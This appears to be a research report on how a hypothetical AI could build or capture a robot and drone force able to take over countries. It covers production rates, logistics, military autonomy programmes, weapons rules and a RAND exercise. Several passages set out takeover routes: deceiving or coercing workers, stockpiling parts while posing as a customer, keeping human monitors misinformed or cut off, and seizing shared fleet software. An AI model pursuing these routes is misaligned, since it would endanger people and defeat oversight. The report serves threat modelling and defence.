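Suppose an AI has a million machines, needs 600,000 of them to control a hostile country of 30 million people, and loses 10% of its remaining machines each month. If it builds no more, it has 1,000,000 × 0.9ᵗ machines after *t* months. It drops below 600,000 during the fifth month and has about 282,000 after a year. Starting with two million machines would delay the shortage only until the twelfth month, because a larger force would lose more machines each month. Starting with one million but halving the loss rate would delay it until the tenth.

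A large stock helps more if the resistance can destroy only a fixed number of machines each month. With losses of 100,000 a month, a stock of one million machines would run short after four months, and a stock of two million after 14.

Attack drones that blow themselves up run down the stock even when they work. In *Drones*, a Royal United Services Institute paper, Tollast (2025) noted that the British Army had received 3,000 FPV drones that August and that the US military had ordered 10,000 for the year. At Ukraine's rate of loss, these would last only several days, though Tollast does not treat Ukraine as a template for the next war. An AI attempting a sudden coup might need only a few days, but an occupation would need factories to keep replacing the drones.

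### How fast factories could make robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimate that in 2025 the world made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots), 570,000 robot arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners.

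Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend much, because it started from a few hundred robots and customers mostly want humanoids for research or marketing. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable, since companies buy them for inspection and security work.

Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate the effect of a sudden rise in demand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. Annual growth in tank production rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold in the United States, and from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold in the Soviet Union. American and European artillery shell production was flat before the war in Ukraine, then grew 1.7-fold a year. From the most comparable cases, they conclude that a demand shock multiplies the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

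That range depends on which cases are comparable. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, although the industry still took four years to build. World production of FPV drones sped up by only about 1.2 times on their figures. Just Security, however, reports that Ukraine's production alone grew from 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, or roughly ninefold a year. Ukrainian workshops could grow so fast partly because China's civilian drone industry already made the parts.

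Humanoids have no such supply of spare parts. Their motors spin fast but with little turning force, so each main joint needs a precision gearbox, called a reducer, to trade speed for force. A fairly simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of those a year. That is enough for either 500,000 humanoids or 750,000 quadrupeds, if nobody else buys any. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

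Suppliers can make more of these gear reducers, which need precise machining but not the clean rooms of a chip plant. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

Building new factories would also cause a delay. With unlimited money, a company in China could probably finish one in six to nine months, while in most Western countries it would take more than two years. American firms could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

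Denain and Rivière then suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027 and estimate the annual rate of production three years later:

| Robot | 2025 output | Achievable rate, end of 2030 | More ambitious but plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

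These estimates assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. They also mostly leave out the speedup expected from robots building robots after the first few waves of production. An AI that people were resisting could not count on those workers. Unless it deceived, paid or coerced them, production would be slower than estimated until robots could do the work. After that, it could be much faster than estimated.

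### How long 164 million machines would take

At 20 machines per 1,000 inhabitants, controlling the whole world would take 164 million machines. The table shows how long factories making humanoid robots would take to build that many, or the 600,000 needed in one country, if every robot went to the AI, output stayed constant and none broke.

| Humanoids a year | World force | Force for one country |
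|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (2025 output) | about 10,000 years | 38 years |
| 500,000 (present gear limit) | 328 years | 14 months |
| 5 million | 33 years | 6 weeks |
| 10 million | 16 years | 3 weeks |

Robots wear out, so a constant rate of production might never build a large enough force. If each humanoid lasted three years, factories making ten million a year could never keep more than 30 million in service. A world force of 164 million would need about 55 million new robots a year just to replace worn-out ones, not counting losses in fighting.

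The most obvious way to shorten the wait is to keep expanding production. If output started at five to ten million a year and doubled annually, the total would reach 164 million in four to five years. Robots that could build robots would make such growth easier to sustain. By Denain and Rivière's staffing figures, about 1% of a year's output of ten million humanoids could replace all the people in the assembly plants. But those figures exclude the people who make the gears, chips and batteries or mine the materials for them.

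The AI might also need far fewer machines. If each did the work of four soldiers, it would need 41 million, which factories could make in four to eight years. If it deployed them at a density similar to that of police, it would need about five million, which would take six months to a year to make. The AI could also conquer one country at a time, or take over robots that people had already bought.

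Drones would arrive much sooner, because factories making 100 to 200 million a year could produce 164 million in 10 to 20 months. But a force of only small drones would be much more useful to an AI for keeping people away from its factories than for governing people.

### Ukraine's drones and China's magnets

Ukraine makes more drones than almost anyone else, but estimates of how many vary widely. President Zelensky claims 10 million a year and hopes to reach 20 million with foreign support, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). TechRadar reports that independent analysts put production at about 4 million in 2025 and expect 5 or 6 million in 2026. Officials sometimes report capacity rather than output, and capacity is higher when orders or money run short. *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense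 Council of Ukraine, 2026) puts capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year.

The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, is misleading. According to the article, deliveries to the state procurement agency rose to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025. That would be an increase of almost 270%, and it covers only what one agency received, not total production.

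Even at the analysts' lower estimate, Ukraine makes about 15 drones for every Russian soldier its drones kill or wound. Many drones do other jobs, such as surveillance or shooting down Russian drones, and others hit vehicles.

Ukraine's defence industry employs more than 300,000 people in nearly 2,000 companies, according to UA.News' *Ministerstwo Obrony ujawniło skalę ukraińskiego kompleksu obronno-przemysłowego*. That is about one worker for every three members of the armed forces. Many of these workers make weapons other than drones, but the figure also leaves out foreign workers who make parts for the drones.

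Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues asked manufacturers how much of each part they make in Ukraine and what they still import. The percentages are approximate because they come from the companies' own reports.

| Part | Ukrainian share | Main imports |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | carbon fibre, mostly from China |
| Radio control links | 70% | chips and circuit boards |
| Flight and motor controllers | 25% | chips and circuit boards |
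| Thermal cameras | 14% | sensors and lenses from China or Europe |
| Motors | 12% | magnets and bearings, nearly all from China |

Ukrainian companies also assemble battery packs, but usually from Chinese cells. Ukraine makes most of the simple parts and imports most of the ones that are difficult to make.

Ukraine has become less dependent on China for drone parts. The Kyiv Post reports that the Chinese share fell from almost all parts in 2022 to about 38% in 2025. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine advances drone production without Chinese components* (2026), the New York Times found that Ukraine could now make drones without parts imported from China. These reports may overstate the change, because a motor assembled in Ukraine can still contain Chinese magnets. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, says the country does not produce magnets, carbon fibre or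 optical fibre on an industrial scale.

Magnets are especially hard to replace. Drone motors need strong magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China produces about 90% of the world's supply. An expert told Tollast that buyers could insist on magnets from elsewhere, but would pay ten times as much. The Kyiv Independent reports that Trent Emeneker, who leads a Pentagon team that approves drones for military use, thinks China could shut down the worldwide drone industry for a year.

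An AI that controlled only one country could therefore run out of drones if another country cut off its supplies. But such a cut-off might not work well. Drones from the Chinese company DJI reached Ukraine despite a stated ban on exporting them to the war, and smugglers or front companies could get supplies to an AI too. Magnets and chips are also small and keep for years, so an AI that planned ahead could stockpile enough for millions of drones while it still looked like an ordinary customer. A cut-off would be much less of a threat to an AI that controlled China.

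### Charging and repair

A force also needs energy where its machines are working. Tollast compares an American quadcopter with a Chinese one, and each flies for around 30 minutes on a charge. A drone like that can't go more than a few kilometres from its charger if it has to return there and spend most of the flight watching something.

Generating enough electricity would be fairly easy. If 600,000 machines used an average of 500 watts each (a figure invented for illustration), they would need 300 megawatts, about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Getting that electricity to machines spread across a country would be harder. Chargers, substations and power lines stay in one place, so people could find and attack them. Diesel vehicles would need refineries and tankers, which are no easier to hide.

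Robots can already do some of the charging. Robot vacuum cleaners return to their chargers, and companies sell boxes where a drone can land and recharge before taking off again. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot changing its own battery. These systems work with equipment designed for them, in places where nobody is attacking it. An AI could standardise its batteries and build chargers to fit, but it would have to protect the chargers and repair any that people damaged.

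Repairs are less predictable. Radio Svoboda's *Унікальний досвід ЗСУ* describes small Ukrainian workshops near the front, where three to ten people fix and modify drones. They solder antennas, swap day cameras for night ones, change radio parts and sometimes rebuild whole drones. One repairer, who was an electrician before the war, says none of this is especially difficult. A skilled robot at a workbench might be able to do much of it, especially with standard parts.

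An army can also move this work back to the factory. *DOT-Chain Defence has launched drone builder for military* describes an online system that lets Ukrainian units choose a drone's frame, camera, motor and transmitter when they order it, so that their workshops have less to do. An AI could also throw damaged drones away. FPV drones cost only $300 to $400 each, according to Just Security, so replacing one may be cheaper than repairing it. But this would make the AI more dependent on its factories and on deliveries to the front.

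An AI-controlled force could not discard larger machines as freely as smaller ones. Ukraine still repairs tanks, for example, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine and NATO Developing New Model for Repairing Military Equipment* (2026) reports plans for repair centres closer to the front. Humanoid robots are also likely to be too expensive to discard whenever a joint fails.

Whether robots could keep each other running depends on how long they work between breakdowns and how long repairs take. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before it breaks, and a robot mechanic needs four hours to fix it. A force of 600,000 robots would then need about 25,000 mechanics, including enough to repair the mechanics. If each repair took 40 hours, it would need 400,000. If each repair took 100 hours, no number of mechanics would be enough, because each would break down as soon as it had finished one repair. Unreliable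 robots could still be useful to an AI if they were quick to repair, but they would need spare parts and a way to get each broken robot to a mechanic.

In 2025, robots could do little of this. Denain and Rivière say most humanoids that year couldn't do much useful work of any kind. They add that better software has often made up for limited hardware, as when the company Physical Intelligence got robots with simple grippers to do high-precision tasks.

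### Cotra and Lee on when AI could do without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems able to sustain themselves without people might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In a debate with Cotra in Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

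Lee is sceptical partly because he has reported on robots that worked well but spread slowly. About six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots made by the company Starship carrying lunches around a university campus. They were simple and seemed useful, but they still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs and low profits. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or more that are affordable and easy to repair.

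He also doubts that such a humanoid is close. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force to a fragile object. Human bodies can work for decades and heal small injuries, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly, and manufacturers would already be producing them in growing numbers. She expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical jobs at about the same time, much as language models did with writing essays, answering questions and programming.

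Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know how to deal with the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because they badly need more chips. An AI that learned quickly could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

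Starship is a rather weak precedent for chip plants, because delivering lunches was never very profitable, while AI companies already want more chips than manufacturers can supply. It may be a better guide to the mines, power lines and small suppliers those plants depend on, where the reward for replacing the last few workers is much smaller. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. That would make business sense, but it would leave people throughout the supply chain.

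Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She thinks the number could fall to thousands well before it reached zero, and that an AI might then manage with a small group of people it had coerced or won over. Lee thinks it would take many more, because the remaining work is scattered. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its tasks needs that person on site.

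If Lee is right, an AI would have to pay, deceive or control workers across the world for decades, and armed groups could threaten its supplies by reaching those workers, but if Cotra is right, that weakness could disappear within about ten years. Either way, an AI could outlast an enemy without fully meeting Cotra's standard, which requires AI systems to keep increasing their numbers indefinitely. It might need only to replace its losses for a few years, and could use stockpiled chips to do so.

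Cotra also considers whether very advanced AI might avoid needing most of this machinery by directing people and robots in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this may be possible but thinks it could take decades to develop. If it worked, estimates based on gears and car factories would be little help in predicting how fast an AI could build a force.

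Cotra says she would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if machines weren't taking over more of the work of making chips and generating power. Lee would expect it sooner if the number of humanoids grew quickly and they became cheaper and easier to repair. Their number is growing quickly, but as long as customers buy most of them for research or marketing, sales are poor evidence that the robots can replace workers.

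## How far government programmes and rules move towards forces without people

An AI that took over a government's machines could use them before it had factories of its own. How much it gained would depend on how many machines the government had and how many of the six jobs they could do. Announcements are a poor guide to either, because governments present weapons years before they have them and call many machines autonomous when they still need a crew.

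### What the United States has ordered and received

In August 2023, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous machines within two years. By the deadline, the armed forces had reportedly received only hundreds. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is taking Replicator's place. The group started in late 2025 with $225 million.

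A separate programme, Drone Dominance, spends about $1.1 billion on small attack drones that destroy themselves on impact. Companies enter their drones in competitive rounds called Gauntlets. Military operators fly the drones, and the companies that perform best get the largest orders. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

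Officials said the first Gauntlet led to orders for about 30,000 drones. But on 25 August the programme's tracking website listed 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered, Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. The companies should have delivered them all within four and a half months, and more than five had passed. Roblin suspects that a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China caused the delay, since the US military is not allowed to use Chinese ones.

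In September, the Pentagon announced plans for about 60,000 more drones. If its purchases reach 200,000, they will equal about 18 days of Ukrainian production at the analysts' lower estimate.

American forces in the Middle East got machines faster by buying finished products. Defence24's *An impressive number. The Pentagon received over 25,000 drones in a year* lists more than 24,000 interceptor drones, 1,300 long-range attack drones and 100 sea drones, at a cost of $782 million in 2026. About 94% of these machines are meant to hit other drones.

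Together, the two efforts had delivered about 39,000 machines, or one for every 33 of the roughly 1.3 million Americans on active duty. That count excludes drones that units bought in other ways, but most of the 39,000 can be used only once.

The Air Force's more ambitious programme, Collaborative Combat Aircraft, is developing jet-powered drones to accompany crewed fighters. Two companies' prototypes first flew in August and October 2025, and the Air Force has talked of buying at least 1,000 drones. Software flies the aircraft, while a person, often in a nearby fighter, gives it tasks. When the Air Force named Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred home for the first unit, it said the drones would need far fewer people than other aircraft because they would not have to fly every day to stay ready. In a war the drones would fly often, so the Air Force would need more mechanics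 to maintain them.

### The $54 billion request

In April 2026, the Pentagon asked for nearly $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, an increase of roughly 24,000% according to Scripps News' *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. Much of that increase comes from relabelling. WOWO's *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* reports that the new figure covers buying, research, training and upkeep across several services, whereas the old one was the budget of a small new office. A fairer measure is the request for all drones and counter-drone defences, which Edwards puts at more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level.

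ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down $53.6 billion of the request. It confusingly calls the whole sum Drone Dominance, the name of a competition that costs about a fiftieth as much.

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed machines | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Moving supplies under attack | 13.5 |
| Software and systems that let machines work together | 4.5 |
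| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

If Congress provided the money, a quarter of it would go to supply. Only about a twelfth would go to getting machines to work together, but that spending could still matter more than the rest because software is cheap to copy.

Congress has not provided the $53.6 billion. The Pentagon put it in a separate $350 billion package, which it hoped Congress would pass through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. The House agreed to a $60 billion package, mostly for munitions and the cost of current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns that the Pentagon may have to spend the whole year on stopgap funding. By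 early December, reconciliation seemed to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators offered $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them in the regular budget instead. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*).

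The same Senate bill would spend far more on people than on drones. The draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) provides $56.1 billion for active-duty Army personnel, which is more than the entire $53.6 billion. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps together get $116.5 billion for personnel, about 19 times what the bill provides for drones. The administration also wants 44,500 more troops. These figures are hard to reconcile with a plan to replace soldiers soon, though they don't rule out doing so later.

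### China, Russia and Ukraine

China's published defence budget gives no figure for autonomous weapons, so most of the evidence comes from parades, state television and satellite images. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large undersea drones and four-legged robots nicknamed "robot wolves". The parade is weak evidence that any unit can use these machines, some of which may have been mock-ups.

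There is better evidence for the GJ-11, a jet-powered drone that the Chinese air force has filmed flying beside crewed fighters. China has also converted old J-6 fighters into drones, and satellite images show some of them at air bases near Taiwan. China would probably use them mainly to exhaust Taiwan's supply of air-defence missiles, and a ground crew would have to prepare each one for its only flight. These aircraft operate alongside armed forces of about two million people. But China could expand its drone fleet faster than the United States because it makes the parts that American companies are short of.

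Ukraine's count of the drones it shoots down gives a rough idea of the scale of Russia's drone use. *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 408,000 drones in the first ten months of 2026, including more than 35,000 long-range Shahed-type drones. That is about 1,400 a day, not counting drones that crashed or got through. Ukraine has a reason to exaggerate, although it says it has video of every shootdown. Russia made its drone troops a separate branch in 2025, and its reported plan to double their number would add operators as well as drones.

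Russia has had less success with more sophisticated machines. Its S-70 Okhotnik, a large jet-powered drone, first flew in 2019. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it.

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces flew 710,564 missions between September and November 2026, according to their commander, quoted in UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). That is about 7,800 a day. The branch had roughly 18,000 people in 2025 and has probably grown since. At its 2025 size, it would have flown one mission a day for every two or three people. The commander says it spent $1,050 for each Russian killed or wounded, or about $53 million over the three months. That presumably excludes wages, but a rich state that wanted a similar force would probably still find the money more easily than the trained crews.

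| Machines | Jobs they take over | Jobs they leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Russian and Ukrainian attack drones | on some models, the last stretch of piloting and aiming | planning, servicing, supplying, authorising, and most piloting and aiming |
| US Collaborative Combat Aircraft | most piloting, and perhaps some aiming | planning, servicing, supplying, authorising |
| China's GJ-11 and converted J-6 | probably most piloting | servicing, supplying, and as far as anyone outside China knows, the rest |
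| Ukraine's ground robots | carrying supplies over the last stretch | loading, repair, and nearly all driving |
| Planned US Army vehicles and boats | driving, and part of supplying | loading, repair, planning, authorising |

The winning drone in one part of the Pentagon's second Gauntlet competition flies itself to a target that an operator has selected, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes Army plans that go further. By fiscal 2028, the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and other fires, resupply boats and machines that clear obstacles. People would still service the machines in all these programmes, and the Pentagon is creating careers for them and for the machines' operators.

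### Who could direct the fleets

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo obtained by Vincent sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin work (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new office already oversees the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the innovation unit behind Drone Dominance and the counter-drone task force (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The Army announced its own autonomy command two days after Hegseth's speech (Demarest, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, 2026).

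The president could create the joint command without a new law, but Congress may have to approve the special funding and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants for it. Defense Daily describes support in Congress as tenuous.

A single headquarters would not by itself let one AI direct all the machines. The new office mostly handles strategy, buying and testing, and the services still spend most of the money. A general in charge of 100,000 stored drones would also still need crews to launch them.

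The software that coordinates the machines matters more. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for software that would turn a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for groups of drones. Under Replicator, it had already hired companies to write software for coordinating hundreds or thousands of machines. Such software has to work with products from many manufacturers to be useful to a commander, which also makes it the most direct way for one AI to control all the machines.

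Buying drones from many manufacturers gives less protection than it seems to, because different drones can run the same software. In 2025, for instance, the American company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that fit drones from several makers. A hidden loyalty or serious flaw in such software would affect every drone that used it. Orders can also be spread unevenly. Nine companies reached the leaderboards of the second Gauntlet, but two of them received orders for 22,000 of the planned 60,000 drones.

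Guidance that took effect in September 2026 tells Pentagon organisations to reuse existing software where they can and to share the code they write, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Sharing code spreads repairs as well as flaws. The same guidance requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. To alter a fleet's behaviour through the normal process, an AI would therefore have to get the change past a human reviewer, and reviewers may find it harder to stop such changes as AI writes more of the code.

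Ukraine has one battlefield data system, Delta, and thousands of separate drone crews. Soldiers logged 1.8 million mission results in Delta in September, according to UA.News. An AI that controlled Delta could mislead commanders about where the enemy was and would know much about where Ukraine's own forces were. But Delta does not fly the drones, so the AI would still need pilots to believe what they saw on their screens.

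### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The main American rule on lethal autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It allows autonomous weapons without requiring a person to approve each attack. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case.

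The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would make the term more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. It would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and require a register of failures and near misses. The office that would check whether the weapons worked as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

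President Trump also ordered a revision of the directive in June, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). A Bloomberg report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* gives a 90-day deadline, which would have fallen in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

Its manual on choosing targets had already changed in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's account, the manual describes humans initiating actions now and envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does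 not select or strike targets by itself.

The change in wording matters because a strike that a human must initiate does not happen if the person does nothing, whereas a strike that an AI initiates and a human monitors goes ahead unless the human stops it. An AI acting against human wishes would have to obtain or forge an approval under the first arrangement, but under the second it would only have to keep the monitor distracted, misinformed or cut off. The new wording appears in a chapter about the future of targeting, and no evidence has emerged so far that American units work that way.

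Some Pentagon AI projects may not follow the department's own guidance. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

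### Anthropic's two exceptions

AI companies can set their own conditions on how the military uses their models. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

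In late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law.

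The dispute was about using AI to aim weapons and authorise their use. Anthropic had not objected to its use in planning, and American forces reportedly used Claude for that in Iran. OpenAI, which made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the time, said that its models would not direct autonomous weapons either, but its contract prohibited this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could relax that restriction by changing its policy. A supplier's conditions are also a weak barrier because the military can buy from someone else.

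Constantin reports that the memo Trump signed in June also bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. There is a good reason for this, since an army that a supplier could switch off mid-battle would depend on that supplier's goodwill. Forethought's warnings about company heads with secret control over an army also support the ban. But the ban removes one of the few ways to shut a model down from outside the chain of command. If a deployed model started to act against its users, its developer might be the first to notice but would have to persuade the Pentagon to act.

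### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), government experts had agreed on the elements of possible rules before a review conference in November 2026, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

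Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked the conference to begin negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept new rules, even though it probably has more use for autonomous weapons than almost any other country.

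Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise that gives experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and pointed out that a month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines, but they could not make the largest military powers join it.

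The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. These rules would cover only lethal autonomy, so even if every country accepted them, governments could still automate piloting, supply, repair and weapons production, which would bring them much closer to a self-sufficient force. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for its operator to choose a target may need only new software to choose one itself, and inspectors looking at the drone would see no difference.

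### Autonomy as a defence

The first argument for buying these machines anyway is cost. American and allied forces in the Middle East have had to fire expensive missiles at much cheaper Iranian drones, which defence officials call a "math problem", according to WOWO. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* reports that Owen West, then head of the Pentagon's innovation unit, argued that adversaries were expanding their drone industries at an alarming rate. Jamming makes some autonomy useful regardless of how many drones the enemy has, and a person may be too slow to direct the defence against dozens of drones arriving together.

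This argument also applies to a war against an AI. Under Lanchester's square law, a human army without many cheap machines would be at a serious disadvantage against an AI that had them. A government that refused to automate anything might keep control of its army but lose the war.

But most of this is an argument for machines that attack other machines. The interceptors that make up nearly all of the Middle East purchases do not need to recognise people, and the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people would not cover them. They would also be among the most useful weapons against an AI, which would fight with drones and robots. Machines that can find and kill people without a human decision would add much less to that defence, and they would be the most useful machines for an AI to capture if it meant to control a population.

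Interceptors still carry some of the same risk. They have to be kept charged and ready, so an AI that took control of them could use them at once, unlike attack drones in a warehouse. It could turn them against the drones people were using to resist it. Separate software for each country's or service's interceptors would limit the damage, but would also make it harder for them to share warnings and divide up targets during a large attack.

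## What exercises and studies say about human countermeasures

People might not have to beat an AI's machines in battle if they could switch off the computers that direct them. To do that, they would have to realise that an AI was attacking them, agree on a response, and have some means of carrying it out. Nobody has had to do this on a large scale, so most of the evidence comes from exercises and technical studies.

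### Fifty people and a cyberattack

In spring 2025, RAND began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as the US president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs, designed for groups of 10 to 16. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The mix ranged from one run in which all but one of the players were analysts to another in which everybody had worked in government.

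The players first hear of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate with people, and their motives are unknown.

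The players' choices depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly ask China for that help while mobilising against it, so a wrong guess could drive away the partner it most needed.

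The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles, all of which made sense whoever was responsible. Once they knew an AI was responsible, players in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

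They thought the United States lacked three capabilities it would need:

- a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI and its attacks quickly
- critical infrastructure that could withstand the attack, with backup systems and secure communications
- a detailed plan, made in advance, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines

The government could not provide all of this alone. Most of the people who could analyse the AI work for private companies, and foreign firms make many of the robots that the government might have to shut down.

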